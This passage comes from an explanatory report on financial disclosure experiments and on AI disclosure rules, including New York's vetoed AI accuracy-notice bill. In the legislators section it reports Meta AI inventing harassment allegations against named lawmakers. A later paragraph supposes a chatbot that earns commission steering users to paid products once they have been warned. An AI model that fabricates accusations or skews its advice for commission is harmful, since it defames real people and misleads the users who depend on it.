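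The seven facts together explain only about 7 percent of the variation in how far people moved. A second model, which included the form's version, experience and other characteristics, explains 22 percent. In that model, readers of the longer form moved about 38 points further toward brokers than readers of the shorter one. A move that large would correspond to an extra comprehension gain of about 42 points, and the average gain was 10. Which form people read therefore mattered much more than how much their test scores improved.

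These results are hard to apply to the forms firms use now. The final rule dropped the word "fiduciary", which had been the one point in advisers' favour, but it also dropped the required cost comparison, which may have favoured brokers. The law firm K&L Gates (2019) notes that firms offering both services may write two separate forms, in which case clients do not see the two in adjacent columns. InvestmentNews' *Fiduciary advocates call on SEC to fix Form CRS* reports that the Institute for the Fiduciary Standard examined the forms of 29 large firms that offer both services and 12 that only give advice. The institute concluded that the forms played down differences in pay and described duties and conflicts in identical language. If so, real readers may be even more likely to think brokers and advisers are much the same, though the institute did not test this on readers.

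### Whether the shift was informed

Wan and Lighthall conclude that the shifts toward brokers were "likely informed, rather than misguided", because the shift was stronger among people who had more investment experience, whose comprehension improved more, or who read the longer form. Each of these findings is weaker evidence for that conclusion than Wan and Lighthall suggest.

Experience made little difference to who switched, although it was linked to movement on the preference scale. Of the people who switched to brokers, 56 percent were experienced, compared with 55 percent of all participants. The researchers tested the switching table and found no reliable difference. Their threshold for experience was low enough that someone could meet it without ever having compared a broker with an adviser.

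Improved comprehension was associated with switching, but much less clearly with the direction of the switch. Scores improved for 84 percent of people who moved to a broker, 85 percent of those who moved to an adviser, and 72 percent of those who did not switch. Among people whose scores improved, 24 percent moved to a broker and 6 percent to an adviser, compared with 14 and 3 percent of everyone else. Improvers were therefore nearly twice as likely to switch, but in both groups about four people went to a broker for every one who went to an adviser.

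Researchers also cannot assign comprehension gains at random. A participant who reads closely is likely to learn more, and may also be more willing to revise her choice for reasons other than what she learned.

The authors' best argument rests on the longer form. The comprehension test covered only facts that appeared in both documents, so it could not measure anything people learned from the longer form's cost comparison. Some people who read that form may have realised that they trade rarely and would pay less at a broker. This would explain why choices differed so much while test scores did not. But the participants did not know how much they were investing, how often they would trade or what either account would cost, so they could not work out which was cheaper. At most they could have applied a rule of thumb to their own habits.

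The experiment also collected data that could have served as a benchmark for suitability. Participants reported whether they preferred to make their own investment decisions, pay by the trade and monitor their own account, or to have a professional decide and monitor for a percentage fee. Comparing those answers with the accounts people chose would have shown, at least roughly, whether the form brought choices closer to preferences, but Wan and Lighthall did not report the answers in the paper.

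The task also differed from a real decision because participants had no money at stake and could not ask a firm the questions on the form.

A broker may suit some of the people who switched better, even though they gave up an adviser's continuing duty of loyalty. The same results therefore don't establish harm either, though advocates of a strict fiduciary duty might read them that way.

### Who gains by switching to a broker

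Suppose two people each have $80,000 and expect to make two $5,000 trades a year. At the typical prices in Schock's guide, a broker would charge each of them $100 to $200 a year in commissions. An adviser who charges 1.5 percent of the $80,000 and includes trades in the fee would cost each of them $1,200. The broker is cheaper by $1,000 to $1,100 a year, or by $1,200 if trades are free.

The first person owns two index funds, adds to them twice a year and does not want to discuss them. If he had an adviser and the form prompts him to switch to a broker-dealer, he is clearly better off, because he saves about $10,000 over ten years, not counting returns on the savings.

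The second has just inherited her money and has never invested before. Soon after she opens her account, the market falls 20 percent and her $80,000 becomes $64,000. She sells everything in alarm and buys back after prices have risen 10 percent, missing a gain of $6,400, or about six years' worth of the price difference between the two accounts. The broker was the more expensive choice if an adviser would have persuaded her to wait, but if she would have held on anyway, the adviser's fee would have bought her little except reassurance.

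Pew Charitable Trusts' *Choice of Financial Adviser Can Dramatically Affect Retirement Savings* (2022) similarly notes that higher fees can be justified when investors receive additional services they want or need.

The same net shift can therefore improve matches or make them worse. In the table below, 100 people choose roughly as the participants in the experiment did. At first, 78 pick an adviser. Later, 21 of them switch to a broker and 5 people switch from a broker to an adviser, leaving 62 with an adviser. The table assumes that an adviser is the better match for 60 of the 100 people and a broker for the other 40. These proportions are invented, because nobody measured suitability in the experiment.

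| | Before reading | After, if mostly people suited to brokers leave advisers | After, if mostly people who need advice leave advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose an adviser | 78 | 62 | 62 |
| Chose a broker | 22 | 38 | 38 |
| Chose an adviser, and an adviser suits them | 52 | 53 | 36 |
| Chose a broker, and a broker suits them | 14 | 31 | 14 |
| Well matched in total | 66 | 84 | 50 |

In the middle column, 18 of the 21 people who left advisers were better suited to brokers, and the number of good matches rises by 18. In the last column, only 4 of the 21 were better suited to brokers, and the number of good matches falls by 16. The experiment's results fit both cases, and anything in between, equally well. Even a form that produced no net shift could do a lot of good or harm, depending on whether the people who moved in each direction were better suited to their new choice.

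### What investors have chosen since 2020

Wan and Lighthall released their study as a working paper in May 2022 and revised it that June. EconPapers, an index of economics research, lists no journal version, and there seems to be no replication. Wan and Lighthall predicted that, with the form in wide use, fewer investors in the real market might choose advisers and more might choose brokers.

Advisers have instead gained clients. They served 64.7 million in 2021, up 6.4 percent from the year before, according to InvestmentNews' *IAA snapshot portrays a thriving RIA sector* (2022), which implies about 60.8 million in 2020. The Investment Adviser Association's *2026 investment adviser industry snapshot shows continued growth in demand* (2026) puts the number at 73.7 million in 2025, about 21 percent more than in 2020. Demand for advisers did not collapse, but it might have grown faster without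 Form CRS, so these figures don't show that the form had no effect.

Clients' money at brokerage firms was already moving into advisory accounts before Form CRS existed, as InvestmentNews' *DOL fiduciary rule pushing broker-dealer assets to fee-based accounts, away from commissions* (2017) reported. A Labor Department rule on retirement advice had sped this up, but the trend was several years old. Firms often steer clients into this move. More than half of brokers' representatives, 331,802 of 639,723, are now also registered as advisers, according to FINRA (2026), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. A client may therefore deal with one person who can offer either account, and that person's recommendation could easily outweigh a two-page form.

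Surveys of investors are no easier to read. Lin, Bumcrot and colleagues (2025), in *Investors in the United States*, report on repeated national surveys of people who invest outside retirement accounts, the latest covering 2,861 of them:

| Share of investors who... | 2018 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| think they pay fees or commissions on trades | 56% | 41% | 41% |
| think they pay fees for investment advice | 20% | 23% | 23% |
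| trade through a particular financial professional | 53% | 44% | 45% |
| trade on a website | 55% | 62% | 62% |
| trade on a mobile app | 30% | 44% | 46% |

The big changes came between 2018 and 2021. Form CRS was introduced in that period, but major brokers also adopted free trading in late 2019, and the pandemic began. Free trading is enough to explain why fewer people reported commissions. Payment for advice rose slightly, whereas a general move away from advisers should have lowered it. These answers all reflect what investors believe, and investors are often wrong about fees. For example, 41 percent of people who owned mutual funds or exchange-traded funds said they paid no fund expenses.

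The stable figures after 2021 are weak evidence against an effect, because the results of surveys of all investors change slowly. In 2024, 8 percent of respondents had begun investing within the previous two years, and 52 percent had been investing for at least ten years. Most had probably chosen a firm long before Form CRS existed.

People who opened accounts in 2020 are a better group to examine. *Investing 2020* (Lush, Fontes and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,291 households that autumn, a few months after firms began handing out the form. Among people who had opened their first taxable investment account that year, 39 percent said they had read all or most of Form CRS, and another 33 percent said they had skimmed it. If only those who read all or most of it had reacted, and their choices had shifted as much as those of the longer form's readers in the experiment, the net shift among new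 investors would have been about 11 points instead of 29.

Many of these investors were probably not choosing between a broker and an adviser. A third had less than $500 in the account, on which a 1.5 percent fee would be less than $7.50 a year. The most common main reasons for opening an account were investing for retirement and being able to start with a small amount. Half said their account offered commission-free trades, and 38 percent did not know whether it charged commissions, which the form is supposed to disclose.

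The FINRA Foundation's *Where Are They Now?* (2023) followed up with these investors almost two years later. The new investors had increased their reliance on financial professionals by 9.3 percent and relied less on their own research, according to The DI Wire's *FINRA Survey*. Financial professionals include both brokers and advisers, so this does not show which type people turned to.

The SEC's rule took effect for all firms at once, so there is no group of investors who made the same choice at the same time without the form, which researchers would need to isolate its effect. They could still compare formats at firms that offer both brokerage and advisory services. Some of these firms might give new clients one combined form and others two separate ones, or a single firm could assign the two formats at random. Researchers could then see which accounts people opened, what they paid and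 how often they traded.

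## Financial disclosures tested against a known better choice

Unlike Wan and Lighthall, other researchers have used tasks with a known right answer. In their experiments, one of two loans costs less, some funds charge much lower fees than others, or participants estimate a price that the researchers already know.

### A drawback shown for only one option

In 2002 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed requiring mortgage brokers, who arrange home loans, to tell borrowers how much the brokers receive from lenders. If a borrower accepts an interest rate above the lender's base rate, the lender pays the broker a premium. By HUD's figures, a rate a quarter of a percentage point higher could bring a premium of $1,000 on a $100,000 loan. The broker can keep this money or use it to lower the borrower's up-front charges. HUD feared that many brokers kept it, and that borrowers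 did not notice because they thought the broker was shopping on their behalf. Lenders that deal directly with borrowers also profit from higher rates, but the proposal did not require them to disclose it.

Lacko and Pappalardo, economists at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, tested the proposal in *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition* (2004). In early 2003, interviewers in eight shopping malls showed 517 people cost sheets for two loans and asked which loan would cost less and which one they would choose. Nearly all the participants had taken out a mortgage before, most within the previous three years.

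Both loans were for $150,000 over 30 years, with the same interest rate and monthly payment. They differed only in their up-front charges, which came to $2,200 for the broker's loan and $2,500 for the direct lender's. The sheets identified the loans only by letter.

Each person saw one of five versions, chosen at random. Two versions listed only what the borrower would pay, and the other three also included the statement about the lender's payment to the broker. In those three, the broker's sheet listed a $4,300 charge minus the lender's $3,100 payment, for a net charge of $1,200. The direct lender's sheet listed a $1,500 charge with no deduction. Other fees added $1,000 to each loan, and every sheet gave the correct total.

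| Version of the sheets | Readers | Correctly identified the cheaper loan | Chose the cheaper loan | Chose the dearer loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUD's 2002 form, no statement | 104 | 89.4% | 94.2% | 0% |
| HUD's 2002 form, with statement | 103 | 70.9% | 65.0% | 25.2% |
| Revised form, no statement | 103 | 90.3% | 85.4% | 2.9% |
| Revised form, with statement | 103 | 71.8% | 69.9% | 15.5% |
| Revised form, statement in FTC staff's words | 104 | 62.5% | 59.6% | 26.9% |

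On average, the statement lowered the share of people who chose the cheaper loan by 23.5 percentage points. The revised form moved the statement to a second page, but this did not prevent the harm. FTC staff had publicly questioned HUD's proposal before the test, but their own wording did no better than HUD's.

The interviewers also showed everyone a pair of loans with identical costs. Without the statement, about four in five people said they would take either loan. With it, 46 to 57 percent chose the direct lender's loan and 5 to 17 percent chose the broker's.

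Participants' comments suggested that some thought they had to pay the broker's premium themselves, or that they owed the full $4,300. Others assumed that the broker's loan had a higher interest rate, although both sheets showed the same one. Some could not follow the statement and avoided the loan because they were unsure what they would owe. Few of the people who chose wrongly mentioned the lender's payment, so the inflated charge above it may have caused more of the wrong choices, though Lacko and Pappalardo call this conclusion somewhat speculative.

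Even people who could explain the statement made more mistakes than people who had never seen it. At the end of the interview, 76 of the 310 people who had seen the statement explained it correctly. Of these 76, 55 percent had answered both cost questions correctly, compared with 36 percent of those who explained it wrongly. Among people whose sheets did not include the statement, 88 percent had answered both correctly. Lacko and Pappalardo point out that some of the 76 may have paraphrased the statement without understanding it.

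The experiment probably overstates how many borrowers the rule would have misled. The sheets left out much of the detail in a real loan estimate, so participants were more likely to notice the statement. They also received only $2 for taking part and were not choosing a loan they would have to repay. Lacko and Pappalardo calculate that if real borrowers made the same mistakes, and each mistake cost $300, borrowers would lose roughly $400 million to $800 million a year. They offer this as an illustration of the possible scale, not an estimate.

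They recommended that forms focus on what the borrower pays and encourage people to compare offers. They suggested that if a form mentions compensation at all, it could explain that both brokers and direct lenders may earn more when the borrower pays a higher rate, but they did not test that wording.

### Information that people read but did not use

The mortgage statement added a confusing number to a simple comparison. A regulator might expect a shorter disclosure to work better, since long documents can hide important facts. In 2007 the SEC proposed letting mutual funds send investors a Summary Prospectus of two to four pages instead of the full prospectus, which can run to hundreds of pages.

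*How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2011) tested the proposal on 186 administrative, clerical and technical staff at Harvard. Each participant divided an imaginary $100,000 among four stock funds and another $100,000 among four bond funds. The researchers paid each person 0.1 percent of the final value of one of the two portfolios, or about $100, so better choices earned slightly more.

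The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups of 62. One group received full prospectuses, another received only summaries, and the third received summaries but could ask for the full prospectuses. Few people asked, so the researchers combined the two summary groups.

The table shows the average total fees on the portfolios people chose:

| Portfolio and holding period | Full prospectus | Summary | Difference (percentage points) |
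|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks, one month | 2.92% | 3.16% | +0.24 |
| Stocks, one year | 3.86% | 4.18% | +0.31 |
| Bonds, one month | 3.11% | 3.21% | +0.10 |
| Bonds, one year | 3.54% | 3.37% | -0.17 |

None of the differences is statistically reliable, and the estimates are precise enough to make a saving of a full percentage point unlikely. The summaries also had no detectable effect on the past returns of the funds people chose, how widely they spread their money or how confident they felt. But people with summaries spent less time on the two portfolios, an average of 22.5 minutes compared with 31.2 minutes for people with full prospectuses.

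The one-month portfolios are the clearest test of whether people chose well. Many funds charge a load, a one-time sales fee that investors pay when they buy or sell. A 5 percent load on a $10,000 investment is $500 whether the investor keeps it for a month or ten years, so it matters most to someone who will sell soon. Every menu included two funds with a load at purchase and two without one, though most of the funds without one charged 1 percent on an early sale.

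Half the participants knew that their payment depended on a single month's returns. They still chose funds with loads averaging 3 percent, 2 points more than the cheapest available. To make up the difference within a month, their funds would have had to outperform the cheapest ones at a rate of about 24 percentage points a year. The summaries did not reduce this mistake.

Beshears and colleagues conclude that people either did not understand loads or did not take them into account. When participants rated eleven possible influences on their choices, fees ranked sixth, well behind past performance. The participants were also better educated than most investors, so lack of schooling is an unlikely explanation. But the small stakes may have contributed, since two percent of a $100 payment is only $2, which some people may not have thought worth the effort.

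The shorter document was no better than the longer one at improving choices. Because everyone in the experiment received some form of disclosure, the results do not show whether people would have chosen equally well without any disclosure.

The study is also relevant to the SEC's later argument that retesting Form CRS would delay its benefits. Beshears and colleagues learned of the prospectus proposal in mid-January 2008 and sent the SEC preliminary results by the end of February.

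### Advisers who know that the client has been warned

In the mortgage and mutual fund experiments, the disclosure could affect only the reader. When a person gives the advice, disclosure may also change the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argue that advisers who have disclosed a conflict of interest may exaggerate more. They may do so because they expect clients to discount their advice (strategic exaggeration), or because admitting the conflict makes them feel free to act on it (moral licensing).

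Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title, gives the full results of two experiments. One involved 147 students and six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. They then suggested a value to an estimator, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high.

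The coin jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers with a conflict suggested an average of $20.16 when the estimator did not know about the conflict and $24.16 when the estimator did. With disclosure, the average estimate was $18.14, but it was this accurate only because guesses that were far too high offset others that were far too low. The typical estimate was off by $6.69, compared with $5.14 without disclosure. The jars were an imperfect test because people tended to underestimate their value, so exaggerated advice could accidentally move an estimate closer to the truth.

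The other experiment, with 261 people, used the sale prices of four houses near the Carnegie Mellon campus in Pittsburgh, which participants could judge more accurately. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses. Estimators and advisers both saw a photograph and a description of each house, but only advisers saw its tax valuation and the prices of similar houses. When disclosure was required, advisers had to write by hand that they earned more if the estimate was high. The houses had sold for about $190,400 on average.

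| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price suggested by adviser | $204,331 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Average amount estimators took off | $614 | $11,216 | $25,609 |
| Average estimate | $202,529 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Estimator's average earnings per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |
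| Adviser's average earnings per house | $1.86 | $2.67 | $2.98 |

Estimators who received the disclosure subtracted about $14,000 more from the advice than estimators who did not know about the conflict, but the advisers had raised their suggestions by about $19,000. With disclosure, the average suggestion was $65,000 too high, and estimators removed only about two-fifths of the excess. They earned over a third less than estimators who had received no disclosure, and this difference was statistically reliable. The increases in the average estimate and in advisers' earnings could have been due to chance.

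People may discount too little because they find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain also describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States, then 281 million. Before answering, they saw a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Different students read that the suggestion was random, that its source might have a motive, that its source was trying to push their answers up, or that its source was trying to push them down. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and none of the warnings had a detectable effect.

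*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reported follow-up experiments on strategic exaggeration and moral licensing. FORRT's register of replication studies lists one direct replication of the paper, by the psychologist Sunita Sah in 2019, and classes it as successful. Advisers again gave more biased advice about house prices when they had disclosed a conflict of interest. However, Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure made estimates higher or less accurate, or that it led estimators to discount the advice more. When she combined her results with the original ones, estimators did earn less with disclosure. The effect on advisers is therefore better established than the effect on the people they advise.

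Other experimenters have found that disclosure can make advice more honest. Cain and Banker (2020) review three examples in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation and clients received feedback. Church and Kuang found the same when clients could punish bad advice, as did Sah when advisers worked under a medical norm of putting patients first.

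Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt, for example, gave advisers such a narrow range of possible values that any suggestion outside it was plainly false, and clients could often see this afterwards. In Church and Kuang's experiment, a client only had to choose sanctions for the system to penalise every adviser who had lied. A real doctor who recommends a sponsor's drug may sincerely believe in it, and the patient may never learn whether another drug would have worked better.

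Cain is defending his own earlier work here, and his experiments were artificial too. The participants were anonymous, had a few dollars at stake and had no professional licence to lose. Both sides still agree that disclosure restrains advisers better when someone can later identify bad advice. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied a version of the coin-jar task in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make a conflict worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

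Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. *Insinuation Anxiety*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports three experiments with medical scenarios and a field experiment in which both parties had money at stake. Disclosure lowered people's trust in the advice, but they also worried that rejecting it would signal distrust of the adviser. Cain and Banker note that this pressure weakens when people can decline without the adviser finding out.

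### Disclosures that changed behaviour as intended

For *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing* (2011), Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse ran a field experiment with customers of a national payday lending chain. A payday loan is a small, expensive loan due on the borrower's next payday, and many borrowers renew it repeatedly. At $15 per $100, the fee for borrowing $300 for two weeks is $45, which can look modest, but someone who renews the loan for three months pays $270. The same debt on a credit card at 20 percent interest would cost about $15 over those three months.

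The most effective disclosure showed borrowers how the fees added up in dollars over several months, beside the cost of borrowing on a credit card. It reduced payday borrowing by about 11 percent over the next four months. The reduction is modest, and some people who borrowed less from the chain may have turned to another lender or gone without something they needed. But the disclosure did change real borrowing decisions in the intended direction. It showed borrowers what they themselves would pay, which the mortgage statement did not, and it totaled the fees and put a cheaper option beside them, which the Summary Prospectus did not.

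People can also respond to evidence of how a firm has treated its customers. Dou and Roh studied mortgage applications after a US consumer finance regulator began publishing complaints about banks in 2013. Applications fell more at banks with more mortgage complaints, and the effect was stronger where the complaints were severe, borrowers were more financially sophisticated, or more lenders competed. This suggests that disclosure is most useful to people who know how to interpret it and have other lenders to choose from, although the study does not establish that the borrowers who went elsewhere got better loans.

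The financial regulators of Australia and the Netherlands argue in *Disclosure: Why It Shouldn't Be the Default* (2019) that disclosure is often less effective than lawmakers expect and can backfire. They recommend that regulators keep disclosure but stop relying on it as the standard remedy, because it cannot by itself make up for complicated products or for sales practices that exploit customers' habits. The experiments support this caution, but the payday result shows that a carefully designed disclosure can help.

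### Three mechanisms and what they predict for AI

A disclosure can draw attention to a drawback of one option when a competing option has the same drawback or a worse one. This happened with the mortgages, and it may also help explain the shift toward broker-dealers that Wan and Lighthall found. If a law required some AI systems, but not others, to publish error rates, users would tend to move toward the systems without published rates, even if those made more mistakes. Researchers can check for this by using options of known quality and varying which one carries the disclosure.

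Disclosure can also make an adviser feel free to give more biased advice. A company that has disclosed that its chatbot earns commission might let it recommend paid products over better ones, reasoning that users have been warned. An experiment that shows every user the same prepared answers cannot detect this effect, because the company cannot change the advice.

Finally, people may read information and not use it, as they apparently did with the fund fees. In that case, users could repeat an AI system's accuracy figure correctly but would still accept its wrong answers as often as before.

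## The vetoed New York accuracy warning and the AI disclosure duties in force

In March 2026 the New York legislature passed a bill, A3411-B, that would have required any generative AI system, which produces text, images, audio or video, to show users a general warning that the system's outputs may be inaccurate. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill in November. Existing AI disclosure laws mostly require other information. Some require providers to tell users that they are dealing with a machine, and others require them to tell business customers how accurate the system is.

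### False claims about legislators

The bill grew out of an April 2024 City & State article, *Meta AI falsely claims lawmakers were accused of sexual harassment*. Reporters typed the names of more than a dozen state lawmakers from both parties, each with the words "sexual harassment", into Meta AI, the chatbot in Facebook Messenger. For most of the lawmakers, the chatbot described allegations, investigations and punishments that had never happened. When the reporters asked directly whether a named person had been accused, it often answered correctly that it had found nothing.

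The lawmakers included Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assembly Member Clyde Vanel, who led the technology panels in their chambers. Both introduced bills the following month.

Meta had responded to the story by saying that its product already included information to help people understand that AI "might return inaccurate or inappropriate outputs". The first draft of the bill required a warning in nearly the same words. If Meta's account is right, the chatbot that prompted the bill already included such a warning, which could not stop it from inventing allegations and could at most have made readers doubt them.

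### From "warning" to "notice"

The table compares Gonzalez's first draft, published in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9450A* (2024), with the text that passed, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025).

| | First draft, May 2024 | Bill passed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Warning | Notice |
| Message | Outputs may be "inaccurate and/or inappropriate" | Outputs may be inaccurate |
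| Display | Conspicuous, and designed to "consistently apprise the user" | Clear and conspicuous |
| Systems covered | Generative AI designed for consumers | Generative AI, with no limit to consumers |
| Maximum penalty | $25 per user or $100,000, whichever is less, for each year | $1,000 per user for each instance |

The final bill would have applied to the "owner, licensee or operator" of a system. Both a shop that licensed a chatbot for its website and the company that built the chatbot would have had to show the notice. The bill also appeared to cover tools that only a company's staff use, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke in *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill*.

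The possible penalty grew as the sponsors softened the wording. If a chatbot with 100,000 users in New York showed no notice, its owner would have owed at most $100,000 a year under the first draft. Under the final bill, the owner could have owed up to $100 million, even if each user counted as only one "instance". The bill did not define that term, and CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, asked whether every session or even every prompt might count as an instance.

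The 2024 session ended before the two chambers agreed on a text. The Senate passed the bill again in March 2025, by 59 votes to 1, as the New York State Senate's *The Stenographic Record* (2025) shows. It later recalled the bill and changed "warnings" to "notices". The Assembly passed the new version on January 28, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Assembly Bill 3411*. The Senate followed on March 9, by 57 votes to 2, as the New York State Senate's *The Stenographic Record* (2026) shows. Senators did not debate the bill before either Senate vote.

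### The case for the notice

Vanel supports AI development and did not want to slow it. He told City & State (*Bill to add AI disclaimers appears ready to pass this session*, 2024) that he wanted developers to make their systems smarter, but "I also want people to understand that they're not perfect." The bill did not restrict what a model could produce or require companies to test anything.

The sponsors could also point out that some companies did not consistently warn users voluntarily. Vanel's office checked eight common chatbots in 2024 and found that only half consistently warned users about errors. When Hochul vetoed the bill, ChatGPT displayed a warning, while Grok, the chatbot from X, had one in its terms of service but not on the screen where people type, as Jon Campbell reported in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). Most people never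 open the terms of service, so they would learn about the risk only by running into an error.

A chatbot's false accusation also hurts the person accused, who may never have used the chatbot or agreed to its terms and cannot avoid the harm by choosing a better product. That person benefits if an on-screen warning leads some readers to check a claim before they repeat it, but the company has little commercial reason to add the warning voluntarily.

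Applying the rule to every company also avoids the problem seen in the mortgage experiment, where a disclosure on only one option drives people toward the other.

The sponsors also made concessions on the wording. They removed "inappropriate", which would have been hard to define, and the phrase about consistently apprising users, which a court might have read as requiring repeated warnings. Vanel told Campbell that he thought he had worked with the industry to make the language "flexible enough to accommodate different types of platforms".

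### The case against it

Opponents objected mainly to the bill's breadth. The American Fintech Council, which represents financial technology companies and banks, complained in a letter requesting a veto, *NY* (2026), that the bill treated general chatbots and narrow, tested tools alike. A bank's assistant that reports a customer's balance would carry the same warning as a chatbot that answers questions about tax law, so the customer would not learn from it which of the two to double-check.

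The council predicted that many users would stop noticing the warning, and that others would take it seriously and distrust correct information about their accounts or payments. The warning would then leave overreliance unchanged in the first group and increase underreliance in the second.

The Business Council, which represents New York employers, argued in *S934-A (Gonzalez) / A3411-B (Vanel)* that the notice should apply only where inaccurate or deceptive output poses a reasonable risk of harm. It wanted lawmakers to exempt internal tools and to tie penalties to actual harm, or at least to protect companies that try in good faith to comply. It also found a weakness in the bill's definition of generative AI as "self-supervised" models, which learn from raw data without human labels. Developers usually train chatbots further on human feedback, so a company might have argued that its chatbot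 fell outside the definition.

CCIA's letter is a less reliable guide to the bill because the association was still quoting the earlier draft in August 2026. It cautioned that a voice assistant might have to speak a warning before every response, based on the phrase "consistently apprise", which the sponsors had already removed. The fintech council used the correct text but still could not tell when a voice assistant would have to give the notice, because the bill required companies to "display" it on a "user interface".

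### The veto

Hochul vetoed the bill on November 20, 2026. In a statement quoted by Campbell, she supported "thoughtful, smart guardrails on AI" but called this bill "inflexible" and "one-size-fits-all", a phrase the fintech council had also used. The notice would have applied to artistic and expressive content that nobody intends as fact, and she thought this might violate federal free speech protections. Trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta had raised the constitutional issue with her. Netflix and the Motion Picture Association also lobbied her office about the bill.

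Hochul did not oppose all AI regulation. Four days later she signed a five-year ban on toys powered by AI chatbots (Willard and Campbell, 2026, *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself*). Vanel hopes to negotiate a new version of the notice with her office in 2027.

### When a state can require a factual statement

Under the First Amendment, courts judge a compulsory notice by one of several tests, and the choice of test often decides the case.

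The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this in his ads. A state may compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of a seller's own service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. The federal appeals court that covers New York later applied this test to notices that simply inform buyers. It upheld mandatory labels on products containing mercury in 2001 and mandatory calorie counts in New York City's chain restaurants in 2009.

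The calorie decision shows that the legal standard is less strict than CCIA told Hochul. CCIA said courts allow compulsory warnings only where the science is "absolute and incontrovertible", as with cigarettes. However, the Supreme Court narrowed the lenient test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), which concerned two California notices for pregnancy clinics. The test did not cover the first notice because it made clinics advertise the state's services rather than their own, and because those services included abortion, a controversial subject. The second notice failed because California had not shown that it addressed a real harm, and because it burdened the clinics too heavily.

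A notice that does not qualify for the lenient test must pass a stricter one. For commercial speech, the state must show that the rule directly serves a substantial interest and restricts speech no more than necessary. The state also needs evidence, because the Supreme Court has refused to accept speculation. If the speech is not commercial, the test is usually stricter still.

A3411-B had a good chance of meeting the lenient test when applied to a chatbot that answers factual questions. The required statement was true, it described the provider's own product, and some providers already displayed it voluntarily. City & State had documented a real harm, and a line of text on a screen is a small burden. New York's algorithmic pricing law similarly requires sellers who personalise a price to tell shoppers that an algorithm set it using their personal data. A federal judge found this requirement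 constitutional, and an appeal was pending when Troutman Pepper Locke wrote about A3411-B.

Social media warnings are more open to legal challenge than AI accuracy warnings. The trade group NetChoice, which also opposed the New York bill, sued over a Colorado law that requires social media warnings for minors. MediaPost's *Tech Group Fights Colorado Law Mandating Social Media Warnings* reports that NetChoice argued the law makes websites comment on the "highly controversial purported effects" of their services on young people's health. A statement that chatbots make mistakes would be much harder to call controversial.

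Hochul's objection is strongest for tools that write fantasy stories or generate film scenes. Fiction cannot be inaccurate in the ordinary sense, so a notice on it prevents no deception, and its maker could argue that the state is interfering with art. That is a reason to limit the bill to systems people use for factual information, rather than to abandon the notice. The consumer limit in the first draft would not have fixed this, since consumers use story and image generators too. A narrower rule is also hard to draft because the same chatbot will write a poem and then answer a question about medication.

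### What evidence the two sides cited

Neither the sponsors' statements to City & State and Campbell nor the opponents' letters cited an experiment on whether an accuracy notice changes what AI users believe or do. Vanel's check of eight chatbots showed that many lacked a consistent notice, but it did not test how notices affect users.

CCIA was the only one of these groups to cite research on how people respond to repeated warnings. It cited a 2019 field study of website consent notices under EU privacy law and a 2023 review of nurses' fatigue with equipment alarms. Both concern signals that interrupt people and call for a response, whereas a chatbot user can simply ignore a line of small text. The studies make it plausible that users would stop noticing the line, but they cannot show how quickly this would happen or whether the notice would help users before then. The fintech council predicted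 both fatigue and distrust without citing any study.

New York might not have needed such evidence under the lenient legal test. In *Zauderer*, the Supreme Court did not require Ohio to survey the public because it considered the risk of deception obvious. A state can therefore successfully defend a required notice in court without evidence that the notice works. Researchers have since tested warnings that an AI system can be wrong, and the results are too mixed to justify confidence on either side.

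### Duties to disclose that the user is talking to an AI

The most common AI disclosure duty is to tell people that they are interacting with an AI. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, requires providers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people are told this clearly, no later than the start of the first interaction. The duty does not apply if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that the system is an AI. Someone who opens an app sold as an AI chatbot may therefore receive no notice, but a caller who hears a lifelike AI voice on a company's phone line should.

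Article 50 also covers synthetic content. Providers must mark it in a way that software can detect, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed to give systems already on the market until December 2, 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. They did not change the August date for the duty to identify chatbots.

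Several US states have rules for companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind users at least once a day, and again in conversations longer than three hours, that they are not talking to a human. Operators must also direct users who express thoughts of suicide to crisis services. The New York State Senate's *Senator Kristen Gonzalez's Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget* (2025) describes the law as based partly on her accuracy bill, but does not list an accuracy notice among the law's duties.

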